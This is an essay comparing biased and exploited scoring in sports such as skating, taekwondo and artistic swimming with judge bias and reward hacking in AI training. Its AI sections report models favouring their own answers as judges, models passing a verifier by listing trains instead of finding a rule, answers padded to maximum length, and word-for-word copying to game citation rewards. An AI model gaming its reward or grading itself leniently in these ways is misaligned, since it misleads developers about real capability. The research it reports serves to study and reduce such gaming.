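| 2018-19 to 2019-20 | 1.92% | Suspended two Chinese judges for bias at the Pyeongchang Olympics, and told its review commission to report suspected national bias at every competition |
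| 2021-22 to 2025-26 | 1.44% | Had the commission compare a judge's total for a skater with her totals for those placed just above and below, and suspended another judge |

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that screening and sanctions worked. The ISU widened the grade-of-execution scale in 2018, the same year as the first drop, and the second drop followed a season that the pandemic had almost entirely cancelled. Liu and Shen have no comparable group of judges who weren't under the extra scrutiny. Their data also start with the return of named marks, so they can't show what effect naming the judges had.

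In the second segment, the premium dropped from 1.75 per cent in the four seasons before Beijing to 1.39 per cent in the four before Milan, while the penalty on rivals who skated before the compatriot stayed at about 0.22 per cent. This may be because the commission was looking for judges who favoured their own skaters. Liu and Shen want the ISU to screen for the penalty as well, and they prefer such monitoring to letting machines mark execution and components.

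### How to measure a judge's accuracy

Judges agree more closely about the best gymnasts, so a mark 0.2 too high is a more serious error for an excellent routine than for a poor one. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) therefore measures each error against the normal error for a performance of that standard, using the panel's median mark as the correct score. In men's artistic gymnastics, the normal error was 0.31 for a routine worth 7.0, 0.15 for one worth 9.0 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5. An extra 0.2 is about two thirds of the normal error at 7.0 and more than twice the normal error at 9.5.

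This puts judges who marked different gymnasts on the same scale, and separates a judge's general generosity, her inconsistency and any extra marks for compatriots. At 21 competitions, men's artistic judges gave compatriots extra marks equal to half the normal error on average, and two thirds when the compatriot was among the top eight in a final. A few judges in the study gave two or three times the normal error. Trampoline and acrobatic judges showed no national bias.

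Heiniger and Mercier found no penalty on rivals in gymnastics, whereas Liu and Shen found one in skating. The sports may differ, but the two studies also used different methods. Heiniger and Mercier defined rivals as gymnasts who finished next to the judge's compatriot. A judge who marks a rival down can push that gymnast further from the compatriot in the results, and then she no longer counts as a rival. Liu and Shen used the start order to avoid this problem.

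In June 2026, the ISU announced rankings of judges for accuracy, consistency and fairness. According to Slater, the rankings draw on three seasons, 84 competitions and more than 500 judges, and the ISU will use them to appoint judges for the next world championships. If accuracy here means closeness to the rest of the panel, the rankings will miss any bias that the whole panel shares, as Heiniger and Mercier's median does. Judges would also have a reason to give the mark they expect from their colleagues, like the gymnastics judge who saw no errors on pommel horse but was tempted to give a safe 9.8.

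### Do model judges favour their own answers?

A model judge is calibrated if its marks match the true quality of answers on average, however good the answers are and whoever wrote them. A judge that is too lenient with everyone is not calibrated. When Mahmoud and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against their reference panel, it wrongly passed 19.8 per cent of science criteria and wrongly failed 4.4 per cent, so its pass rate was about 15 percentage points too high.

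Favouritism is a separate fault. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it by looking only at criteria that an answer fails and counting how often the judge passes them anyway:

$$\text{self-preference ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

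A judge that passes 15 per cent of its own failures and 10 per cent of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that passes 30 per cent of both has a ratio of 1, even though it is a worse judge.

Pombal and colleagues tested twelve models as judges. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test, most of the models favoured their own work. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, but it also had the highest ratio, about 20, meaning it was far more likely to make mistakes in its own favour. On a test of following simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1.

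On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, after allowing for its general strictness. A small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, while the two Llama models had self-preference ratios below 1. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on factual accuracy, which resembles the pattern in skating. The match is only partial, because GPT-5's highest ratio was on programming, where marks don't depend on taste.

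Other researchers have found favouritism towards a judge's whole model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, after allowing for quality, and that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models judge one another in pairs. Counting ties as half a win, Gemma's answers won 54 per cent of the time when a Gemma model was the judge and 46 per cent with the other three judges. Across the four families, the advantage of having a judge from the same family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

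Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers, much as Liu and Shen compared judges on the same performance. By this measure, Qwen and Yi both had an advantage of 7.6 points. Comparing how one judge treats different families misleadingly makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost fair, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

These studies tested judges but did not train models against them. GRPO scores the policy's answers relative to one another, so a judge's bias would cancel out unless it gave some answers a larger bonus than others. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned higher probability to text from their own model family, and that controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. If a verifier gives more credit to text that resembles its own, training could push the policy towards the verifier's style whether or not the answers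 improve.

### How many opinions does a mixed panel contain?

Mixing model families reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from five families by majority vote. The vote showed less self-preference than the individual judges and was at least as accurate, though some of the bias remained. The results also depend on which families are on the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the families altered 18.5 per cent of the results compared with a balanced panel.

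Mixing does much less about mistakes that models have in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To see how much independent information the panel held, he used a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

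Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and as one if they always make the same mistakes ($\rho = 1$). For the nine models, $\rho$ was 0.39, so they counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6.

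The nine-model panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the questions and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent these shared errors. The most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, and a panel with only the best model from each family was worth only 1.9 independent votes.

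*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when every judge had the same prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels, and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still beat every individual judge. Even when a panel doesn't beat its best judge, it can be the sensible choice, because a developer without a set of correct answers can't tell which judge is best.

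Kohli's tasks have one right label per question, so his figures may not apply to marking long answers against a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong verifiers fail in the same ways, which suggests that models share errors in rubric marking too. If the errors of the three models in their reference panel were as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, the three would be worth about 1.7 independent votes.

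People also make the same errors as each other, but less often than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same questions were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as his nine models were worth. A developer who already has several model judges may therefore learn more from adding a few human judges than from adding another model.

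## What happens when sensors or software do the judging?

Some sports have tried to stop biased judging by leaving judges less to decide. Amateur boxing had them press a button whenever a punch landed, taekwondo put sensors in the fighters' equipment, and gymnastics now uses cameras to measure body positions. Better equipment can make these systems more accurate, but it doesn't help when they record something other than what the sport wants to reward.

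### Boxing's red and blue buttons

At the 1988 Seoul Olympics, the American boxer Roy Jones Jr. lost a final 3–2 to Park Si-hun of South Korea, although he landed 86 punches to Park's 32, by the count in BoxingScene's *Roy Jones Jr I Stopped Watching Olympics Over Scoring*. All three judges who voted for Park were eventually suspended. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the International Olympic Committee had told the amateur boxing federation to eliminate biased scoring or leave the Olympics.

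The federation introduced computer scoring at its 1989 world championships. Five judges around the ring each had a red button and a blue one. A punch counted if at least three judges pressed the same button within one second, and the boxer with the most counted punches won. Three corrupt judges could still decide a bout, as three judges had in Seoul, although Sports Illustrated's *On the Button* (1992) predicted that the system would end the worst decisions.

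The rule favoured punches that were easy to see. Suppose each judge has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a long, straight punch and pressing in time, but only a 30 per cent chance with a short punch to the body at close range. If the judges' misses are independent, the computer counts the long punch 94 per cent of the time and the short one 16 per cent. A single judge is less than three times as likely to catch the long punch as the short one, but the computer is nearly six times as likely to count it.

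At the 1992 Olympics, the American boxer Vernon Forrest complained that the scoring system favoured fighting from long range. The Los Angeles Times' *BARCELONA ’92 OLYMPICS : STILL A FEW BUGS IN SYSTEM* (1992) also described two boxers who got no points for rounds in which they hit their opponents hard enough for the referee to stop and count. In the first 104 bouts, 12 boxers finished without a single point. Rappler later noted that body punches, which wear an opponent down, had earned boxers very little.

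Boxers therefore had good reason to keep their distance and throw punches that three judges could see. The evidence that they did so comes from boxers and reporters, not punch counts. A columnist for Seconds Out overstated the case in arguing that the computer must be missing many good punches because boxers threw fifty a round and bouts ended 9–7. Many thrown punches miss or hit the opponent's gloves.

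The federation first tried to make the count more accurate. In 2011 it dropped the one-second rule, which critics said depended too much on ageing judges' reaction times, according to Sky Sports' *Amateur Boxing Q&Q* (2011). At the 2012 Olympics each judge kept a separate tally, and the computer used the three most similar scores for each boxer, as Greisman explained for BoxingScene. But according to *New AIBA Scoring System*, a notice about the change, the definition of a scoring punch did not change. A punch that stunned an opponent still earned no more than any other clean punch.

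In 2013 the federation stopped counting punches and adopted the system professionals use, in which the winner of a round gets 10 points and the loser 9 or fewer. Sports Illustrated's *With a new scoring system, boxing ready for an Olympic fight* (2016) called this the end of a 25-year search. Judges could again reward hard punches and control of the fight, but they could also more easily favour one boxer. In 2021 an investigation led by the lawyer Richard McLaren reported that officials had manipulated bouts at the 2016 Olympics, the first to use the new scoring.

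### How a taekwondo sensor registers a kick

Taekwondo went further than boxing and let equipment decide whether a kick scores. With ordinary chest protectors, judges gave a point for a kick that made a clear sound and a visible impact. An electronic protector contains a pressure sensor and a proximity sensor, according to *Development of an Inertial Sensor Module for Categorizing Anomalous Kicks in Taekwondo*. In the version used at the 2012 Olympics, fighters also wore magnets on their feet. If a kick lands with more force than the threshold for that weight division, the system awards the points. Electronic headgear followed at the 2016 Olympics.

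The choice of equipment affected how people fought. *From cumulative points to the 'Best of Three' system* (Almeida, Aedo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes an early Adidas system that measured compression and needed a much harder kick, which suited a traditional, powerful style. Later systems with magnetic sensors favoured speed and precise touches.

The resulting style is called foot fencing. Fighters hold up the front leg and use it to jab and block. A front-leg kick is usually weaker than a back-leg kick, but it travels a shorter distance and leaves the fighter less exposed. *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation* (Moenig, 2017) compared four men's world championship finals from 2007, before the sensors, with four from 2015. The average number of front-leg kicks per fighter rose from 5.5 to 79.

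The average number of back-leg kicks rose only from 24.5 to 27, but the 2015 finalists differed widely. Three of the eight threw more than 50 each, while the other five threw 18 or fewer. The sample is small, and Moenig found it increasingly hard to say what counted as a kick, because fighters kept a leg in the air and kicked several times without putting it down.

Fighters also invented kicks that would score only with sensors. In the "monkey kick", the fighter swings a foot inwards and touches the opponent with its inner edge. Moenig thinks human judges would have rejected most of these kicks for lack of power, but officials at international events couldn't overturn the sensor's score. In Korea, judges began to penalise the monkey kick and take away the points it had earned.

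A more accurate sensor would not have solved this problem. It might have stopped the faintest touches from scoring, but a monkey kick that reached the threshold would still have counted, because the sensor measured contact and pressure but not technique, which the sport was also meant to reward.

### Matches with and without sensors

Cho, Eom and Jang (2020), in *Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors*, compared 55 matches at a 2011 Korean university championship, which used ordinary protectors, with 55 at the 2012 world university championship, which used electronic ones. Fighters threw almost the same number of kicks at both, about 2,400 to 2,500, but chose different ones:

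| Type of kick | Share of all kicks, ordinary → electronic | Share of these kicks that scored, ordinary → electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Roundhouse to the body | 56.5% → 44.7% | 39.4% → 10.7% |
| Turning or back kick to the body | 13.5% → 8.7% | 21.6% → 7.0% |
| Pushing kick to the body | 11.1% → 19.3% | 15.6% → 5.0% |
| Any kick to the head | 10.4% → 19.8% | 26.2% → 12.6% |

The table only partly supports the usual explanation, that fighters switched to weak kicks because the sensor made it easy to score with them. Pushing kicks became more common, but only one in twenty scored, the lowest rate of any type of kick. Fighters may have used them mainly to keep an opponent away. Moenig's complaint about easy points is also about later equipment.

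Kicks to the head are easier to explain. Judges still scored them because the headgear had no sensors yet. A head kick was less likely to score than a roundhouse to the body when fighters wore ordinary protectors, but slightly more likely when they wore electronic ones. In 2012 it was also worth three points, while an ordinary kick to the body was worth one. So the electronic protectors seem to have led fighters to aim for the head more often.

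Head kicks rose from 6.5 to 33.5 per cent of the total in the lighter divisions but fell from 13.3 to 1.4 per cent in the heavier ones. The two events drew different fighters, so the equipment may not account for all of these changes.

### Taekwondo's rule changes and the case for sensors

World Taekwondo, the international federation, has since changed both the points and the format:

- In 2016 it began to penalise fighters who held up a leg for more than three seconds to block an attack.
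- In 2017 it raised a kick to the body from one point to two. By June 2018 a turning kick earned four points to the body and five to the head, according to *Application of the Polar Coordinate Technique in the Study of Technical-Tactical Scoring*.
- In 2022 it made each match the best of three rounds, with the score returning to zero after each, so a fighter could no longer build a lead early and defend it for the rest of the match.
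- In 2026 it raised a turning kick to the head to six points.

Matches did become more active. Almeida and colleagues cite an analysis of the Tokyo Olympics in which fighters spent about 1.5 seconds bouncing for every second of attack, compared with six to eight seconds before 2008. The Tokyo Games predated the best-of-three format, and a busier match can still consist of light kicks. Penalties also rose by 35 per cent after 2017, close to what Moenig feared when he warned that they might decide matches. In January 2026, USA Taekwondo told its members in *WT Kyorugi Updates* (2026) that referees should now penalise leg-lifting only when it clearly affects the match.

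World Taekwondo has also added sensors to the gloves. Punches had nearly disappeared from the sport, and Almeida and colleagues see the gloves as an attempt to bring them back. The sensors measure only the impact of a punch, while judges assess its accuracy, according to *Sport-Specific Assessment for Change of Direction Ability in Taekwondo*.

The case for the sensors is that they made scoring fairer. Moenig wants them removed, but he accepts that they ended accusations of match manipulation and greatly reduced disputes. Some evidence suggests that they also removed a bias towards red. At the 2004 Olympics, fighters in red won more often than those in blue. In a later experiment, referees scored videos of the same fights with the colours digitally swapped, and gave more points to whichever fighter appeared in red.

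*The Relationship between the Color of Electronic Protectors and the Outcome* (Apollaro, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) found no overall advantage for either colour in 1,155 electronically scored matches from Italy and Uzbekistan. Results differed by colour in eight of the 32 groups examined, with four favouring red and four favouring blue. This supports the claim that sensors ignore colour, but the study didn't test for favouritism towards particular fighters or countries.

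Coaches still disputed scores at the 2024 Olympics, where 44 per cent of their video appeals changed the points and altered the result of a round, according to research cited by Almeida and colleagues.

### Cameras in gymnastics and skating

The Japanese company Fujitsu has been developing a judging support system with the gymnastics federation since 2017. For its first use in competition, at the 2019 world championships, the organisers asked all 527 gymnasts to let laser sensors scan their bodies (NDTV, 2019). The current system uses high-definition cameras to build a three-dimensional model of the gymnast in motion, according to R&D World. Fujitsu (2023) announced that the system was ready for all ten men's and women's apparatus at that year's world championships in Antwerp.

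Such a model is useful because many gymnastics rules depend on body shape. In a layout somersault the body should be straight, while in a pike it folds at the hips. The layout is usually worth more, so a gymnast loses difficulty points if officials decide her layout was a pike.

These decisions caused complaints at the October 2026 world championships in Rotterdam. The coach Rick McCharles, who supports the project, wrote in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026) that officials had downgraded some layouts and pikes that had passed weeks earlier. He assumed the software was responsible and called the change unethical and unfair. He also said the software can't analyse a curved body line. *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) reports that Hardy Fink, a veteran judge who attended, sent the federation a long list of concerns.

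McCharles may be right about the cause, but stricter decisions don't show that the software was wrong. Judges may have been too lenient before, and the cameras may have revealed bends they had missed. But if the software treats a gently arched back as a bend at the hips, it could classify good layouts as pikes. There seems to be no published error rate for Rotterdam to settle the matter. In their interview study *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation*, Allen, Fenton and Parry had already remarked on how little research evaluates the system.

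Even an accurate system can be unfair if officials introduce it without warning. Gymnasts had chosen their skills for judges who tolerated a certain amount of bend, and they then had no time to change their routines.

The federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, wants AI to help judge the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles and reduce scoring errors, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026), which cites an interview with The Athletic. He has also said he dreams of having no judges at all. In *Watanabe* (2026), McCharles proposes that computers measure height, distance, alignment and angles while people continue to mark artistry.

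Skating is moving more cautiously. Smart Vision, a system from the timekeeping company Swiss Timing, already provides data on skaters' performances. The ISU (2026) describes helping officials as a long-term objective.

Cameras would probably help the technical panel most, since they could measure whether a skater completed a jump's rotations. Composition, one of the component marks, has no angle or height to measure. If the ISU gave cameras only the measurable decisions, any favouritism in the component marks would remain. To reduce it, Liu and Shen suggest keeping judges from the leading skaters' countries off the judging panel where possible.

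### When a program checks the answer

Developers of AI models can avoid using judges when a program can check an answer, for example by running code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program isn't subject to national bias or fatigue, and it avoids the marking errors that weak model verifiers make. But it checks only what its author thought to include. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a code checker that runs only a few known tests can reward a program that doesn't do its job, and proposes attacking the checker before training to find such gaps.

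In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the check was accurate but incomplete. They showed models a set of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule for telling them apart, such as "trains with a red car go east". A program checked only whether the answer sorted those trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead of looking for a rule. The list was correct for every train shown, so it passed, but it couldn't be applied to a new train.

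To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and rechecked the same answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names fails. Models from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, which had been trained on rewards checked by a program, took the shortcut. Older models such as GPT-4o, which had not been trained this way, never did. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, with 458 in the harder half of the test and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

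These models differ in more than their training, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two identical models, one with the original check and one with the check that renames the trains. The first increasingly learned to pass without finding a rule, while the second showed almost no gap between passing and finding one. The stricter check was no more precise about the trains in the example, but it tested whether the model had found a rule, which is what the researchers wanted. They used only one type of puzzle, so it is unclear how common this behaviour is elsewhere.

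*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how much harm a faulty checker does. In one, training can withstand a checker that is wrong up to 20 per cent of the time, and any exploitation of the checker comes from tendencies the model already had. In the other, training makes exploitation worse.

The type of error may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and a random 20 per cent of wrong ones. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.2 on average, so training still favours correct answers. If the checker instead always passes one kind of wrong answer, that kind also gets 1. Training then no longer favours correct answers over that kind, and the model may settle on it if it is easier to produce. Awarding points for the monkey kick was an error of this second type, because fighters could practise the kick.

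A rising reward won't reveal such errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that it can be impossible to tell how many accepted answers were correct, even from a complete record of training. Its proposed correction, which requires someone to audit some of the answers independently, reduced exploitation in simple simulated decision problems.

Another approach is to add a judge, because a program can confirm that a reply has the required number of words but not that it does what the user wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work in which a second model checked whether replies did what the user wanted during training. The second model takes extra memory and computing time, and it can make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit.

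## Which rule changes reduce gaming?

Better sensors and screening of judges help officials apply rules correctly, but competitors can still exploit a correctly applied rule. To prevent that, rule makers have to change what earns points. They can make competitors declare their content in advance, limit how much of it counts, revise the rules often, or penalise faults more heavily. Developers of AI models have also tried scoring outputs on a random part of the rubric, and searching the rubric for loopholes before training starts. Most of these remedies close some loopholes but give competitors a reason to look for others.

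### Declaring a routine in advance

Artistic swimming, formerly called synchronised swimming, adopted a strict form of advance declaration in 2023. The coach now submits a card listing every element and its difficulty in order. Technical controllers compare the swim with the card, using video if necessary. If any part of an element is missing or differs from the card, the difficulty of the whole element drops to a low base mark. In June 2023, World Aquatics, the sport's governing body, set this mark at 0.5 for every hybrid (a sequence of leg movements performed head down), according to its *Introductory Guide for the Application of Declared Difficulty* (2023). Team lifts and throws have the same base mark.

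**Element score = declared difficulty × factor × average execution mark**

The factor controls how much each type of element counts. In an example from Inside Synchro's *Changes to the Hybrid Difficulty and to the Factors*, an acrobatic element with a difficulty of 2.45, a factor of 0.7 and an execution mark of 9.00 earns 15.435 points. At base mark, the same element would earn 0.5 × 0.7 × 9.00 = 3.15 points, a loss of 80 per cent, however well the team swam the rest of it.

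A base mark loses a swimmer more points on a long hybrid than on a short one. At the 2023 world championships in Fukuoka, the Greek soloist Evangelia Platanioti declared a hybrid with a difficulty of 11.50. With the factor of 0.4 for technical routines and an assumed execution mark of 8, it would earn 36.80 points, or 1.60 at base mark. Inside Synchro's *Inui Yukiko Defends World Technical Solo Title in Fukuoka* reported that she got full credit for that hybrid, but a base mark on her last one dropped her from second in the preliminary round to fourth in the final.

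The rule should discourage swimmers from declaring more than they can do. Suppose a swimmer can reliably complete a hybrid worth 8.0 and considers adding a rotation worth 0.7. If she misses the rotation, she gets only 0.5 for the whole hybrid. To break even, she needs a (8.0 − 0.5)/(8.7 − 0.5), or 91 per cent, chance of completing the rotation, compared with 17 per cent for a skater's quad Lutz.

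### How often base marks decided results

Base marks were very common in Fukuoka and much rarer at the Paris Olympics a year later:

| Event | Entrants with a base mark |
|---|---|
| Fukuoka, technical team preliminary | 18 of 22 |
| Fukuoka, technical duet final | 9 of 12 |
| Paris, technical team | 1 of 10, after appeals |
| Paris, acrobatic team | 1 of 10 |
| Paris, free duet | at least 3 of 18 |

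In the Fukuoka duet final, the three pairs without a base mark took the medals. The winners, Moe Higa and Mashiro Yasunaga of Japan, had qualified last, with two base marks. The previous year's three medal-winning pairs all received base marks and missed the podium, according to Inside Synchro's *Japanese Duets Win Two More Golds in Fukuoka World Championships*. In the technical team final, China had the highest declared difficulty but finished seventh because of two base marks. Inside Synchro's *Spain Wins Technical Team Gold at Fukuoka World Championships* described China's performance as the best.

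Easier routines don't seem to explain the drop by the time of Paris. Spain declared a difficulty of 51.15 in the technical team event there, while the highest in the Fukuoka preliminary was 40.20. These totals aren't strictly comparable because World Aquatics had changed the difficulty rules for hybrids in between. Swimmers and controllers had also spent another year learning the system.

Some calls were still doubtful. Japan and the United States won appeals against base marks in the Paris technical team event more than an hour after it ended. Inside Synchro's *Paris 2024* (2024) reported that they moved up to third and fourth, pushing Italy and France down to fifth and sixth. The Americans went on to win the silver medal by 13.6 points, according to Inside Synchro's report on the team final. The team in the earlier example would lose about that much from one base mark.

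Winning didn't always require a high declared difficulty. According to Inside Synchro's report on the Olympic duet final, China's Wang Liuyi and Wang Qianyi took the title with a free routine that had the tenth-highest difficulty. They won because they had led after the technical routine and got the best artistic marks in the free.

### What swimmers did with the cards

Coaches began to choose the difficulty they declared on the card strategically. Spain's coach, Mayuko Fujiki, told Martín in *Paris 2024* that teams used to spend the month between competitions polishing a routine, but now added difficulty, sometimes in the last three days, for example by turning four times instead of three. Others removed movements that controllers might not credit. Austria's Alexandri sisters missed a duet medal in Fukuoka because of a base mark, then took three rotations out of their free routine and qualified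 first.

In Inside Synchro's *Fix Our Sport*, an unnamed athlete at the 2024 world championships complained that swimmers were filling their hybrids with a rotation coded R7 "because it's convenient". The athlete said most execution marks fell between 6.75 and 8.5, however high or low the swimmer was in the water. Before the factor is applied, a hybrid worth 4.0 with an execution mark of 8.5 scores 34, while one worth 8.0 with a mark of 6.75 scores 54. Doubling the difficulty therefore raises the score even if execution falls from the top of that range to the bottom.

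The athlete also objected that a swimmer who performs 19 of 20 movements correctly gets the same base mark as one who performs a single movement. The proposed remedy was to credit the other 19. This would be fairer to the swimmer but would also bring back the incentive to overdeclare. If a swimmer who missed a rotation lost only that rotation's 0.7, adding one could never lower the difficulty score, although it might lower the execution mark.

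Some coaches and athletes nonetheless preferred the new system. The American coach, Andrea Fuentes, told Martín that people used to know the whole podium before a competition began. Her team failed to qualify for the Tokyo Olympics and won silver in Paris. *Fix Our Sport* calls the new system broken but still more promising than the old one.

AI training has no close equivalent of the coach card, but citations serve a similar purpose by identifying what the verifier should check an answer against. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for information and write long answers with a supporting passage for each claim. They rewarded accurate citations, which can encourage a new form of gaming in which a model copies a passage word for word so that its claim is sure to match the source.

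### Limits on what counts

A cap removes the reward for doing more of the same thing. Skating limited its second-half bonus, and rhythmic gymnastics capped apparatus difficulties, but skaters responded by putting their most valuable combinations where they still earned a bonus. Lowering an element's value, as gymnastics did with dangerous vaults, discourages the element without banning it.

World Aquatics limited repetition in artistic swimming routines in 2025, as Inside Synchro's *An Overview of the Updated Artistic Swimming Rules and What They Mean* (2025) describes. A swimmer can declare at most five movements from one family in a hybrid, and at most three that use the same technique. A free routine must include every family that applies to the event, and teams can't repeat an acrobatic element. But World Aquatics also split rotations into two families, spins and twists, so a hybrid can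 still contain ten rotations, five spins and five twists, if it includes at least two kinds of each.

The governing body also removed a 0.5 bonus for full synchronisation. That bonus had discouraged long cadences, in which swimmers perform a movement one after another, even though the technical team routine required a cadence. One remaining bonus added 0.2 for each change of formation, with no limit. According to Inside Synchro's *Rule Updates for the 2026 Season* (2026), only six changes per hybrid count from 2026, and teams can no longer repeat a bonus in their platform lifts because they had overused some bonuses.

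Ranjuo Tomblin, a British champion, told World Aquatics that routines under the old rules had become "really repetitive and a bit boring" and that the 2025 rules encouraged creativity. Others whom World Aquatics interviewed agreed. Coach cards already list the movements in routines, so counting the different movements before and after the change would provide better evidence.

AI rubrics often reward the same content more than once. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows a 16-item rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One item rewards giving the peak age of two to three years, and another rewards giving the same figures in a separate sentence. A third requires each of two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice. A cap like the one in swimming would group such items and give credit for them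 only once.

A length limit is a cruder cap, and it didn't prevent padding. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that in the science training run without their remedy, every answer late in training reached the maximum length. Much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

### How often to revise the rules

Gymnastics generally gets a new code each Olympic cycle. Artistic swimming's rules are also supposed to change every four years, but they have needed several changes since 2023. The ISU issues a new table of skating values each year.

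The first change came within months. World Aquatics held three World Cup events under its draft factors, then hired an outside expert to analyse the scores. In the acrobatic routine, elements made up nearly 70 per cent of the total instead of the intended 60, according to emails in USA Artistic Swimming's *2024 rule changes* (2023). World Aquatics lowered the factors for hybrids and for elements in the acrobatic routine mid-season, and raised several others in technical routines. Soon afterwards it changed the bonuses and base marks with immediate effect. The American federation waited until 2024 to apply the changes at its own events.

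In free routines, World Aquatics wanted elements and artistic impression to count equally, but the split was often closer to 60–40. For 2026 it adjusted the factors again and made transitions, the movements between elements, worth 45 per cent of the artistic mark. Judges base half of the transition mark on complexity. If elements and artistic impression do count equally, the complexity of transitions is worth about 11 per cent of the total score, so swimmers now have a reason to add difficulty to parts of a routine that used to be simple.

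Frequent rule changes tire people and make scores hard to compare from one season to the next. In 2026 World Aquatics postponed the usual update of required elements to give athletes, coaches and officials a year to settle.

Shao and colleagues revise their rubrics at every training step. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes initial criteria for each question, which stay in use throughout. During training, a model compares the policy's answers to the same question and adds positive criteria, which reward strengths or new information that the rubric missed, and negative criteria, which penalise tricks such as copying sources word for word.

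To keep the list short, the program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top. With four answers, a criterion that two of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it ranks above a criterion that only one meets, which has a standard deviation of 0.43. Under this rule, the ISU would have dropped spin levels from the 2018 Olympic women's free skate, where all thirty spins by the top ten reached level 4.

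The resulting model, DR Tulu-8B, averaged 65.6 on four tests of long research answers, up from 53.9 before this stage of training. OpenAI's much larger Deep Research system averaged 64.9. The gain also came from separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so we can't tell how much the changing rubrics contributed.

Selecting criteria by how much answers differ may encourage gaming. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. Its quality score late in training was 27.0 per cent, against 28.2 with ordinary weights. They suggest that answers may differ most on the criteria the policy is just learning to game. Shao and colleagues also add criteria against tricks as they appear, which may reduce this risk, but the two methods haven't been compared under the same conditions.

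Online Rubrics Elicitation, a related method, compares pairs of answers during training to find missing criteria. In either method, a higher reward late in training may come from an easier rubric rather than a better answer, so developers need a separate test that stays the same.

### Penalties for faults

A fixed penalty matters less when total scores rise. Inside Synchro expected artistic swimming's penalties for serious violations to increase to 8 points in 2025, because totals had risen so much that smaller penalties hardly affected them. Even then, a swimmer would lose only 8 points for deliberately using the bottom of the pool, whereas Platanioti would have lost about 35, under the assumptions above, if she had received a base mark for missing one movement in her longest hybrid.

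An AI rubric can have the same imbalance. A 4-point penalty for a dangerous recommendation is large if the other criteria total 10 points, but an answer can easily make up for it if they total 100. The penalty needs to be larger than anything the policy can gain by committing the fault.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) describes RIFL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow complex instructions. One model writes the rubric, and a specially trained verifier grades the answers against it. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, RIFL also adds a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known ways of gaming the reward. The method as a whole significantly improved instruction following.

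A fixed list of penalties is easy to inspect, but it covers only tricks that someone has already noticed. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write penalties in advance, and these had no measurable effect. Shao and colleagues instead had a model write them after it was given the policy's answers, much as Korean taekwondo judges began to penalise the monkey kick once fighters were using it. A trick can still raise the policy's reward until a person or model detects it.

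Penalties can also make competitors too cautious, as when college gymnasts cut tumbling passes to avoid deductions.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues, several of them at Scale AI, try to stop a policy from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, their method removes a random share of the criteria for each question, always keeping at least three. The reward becomes

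$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

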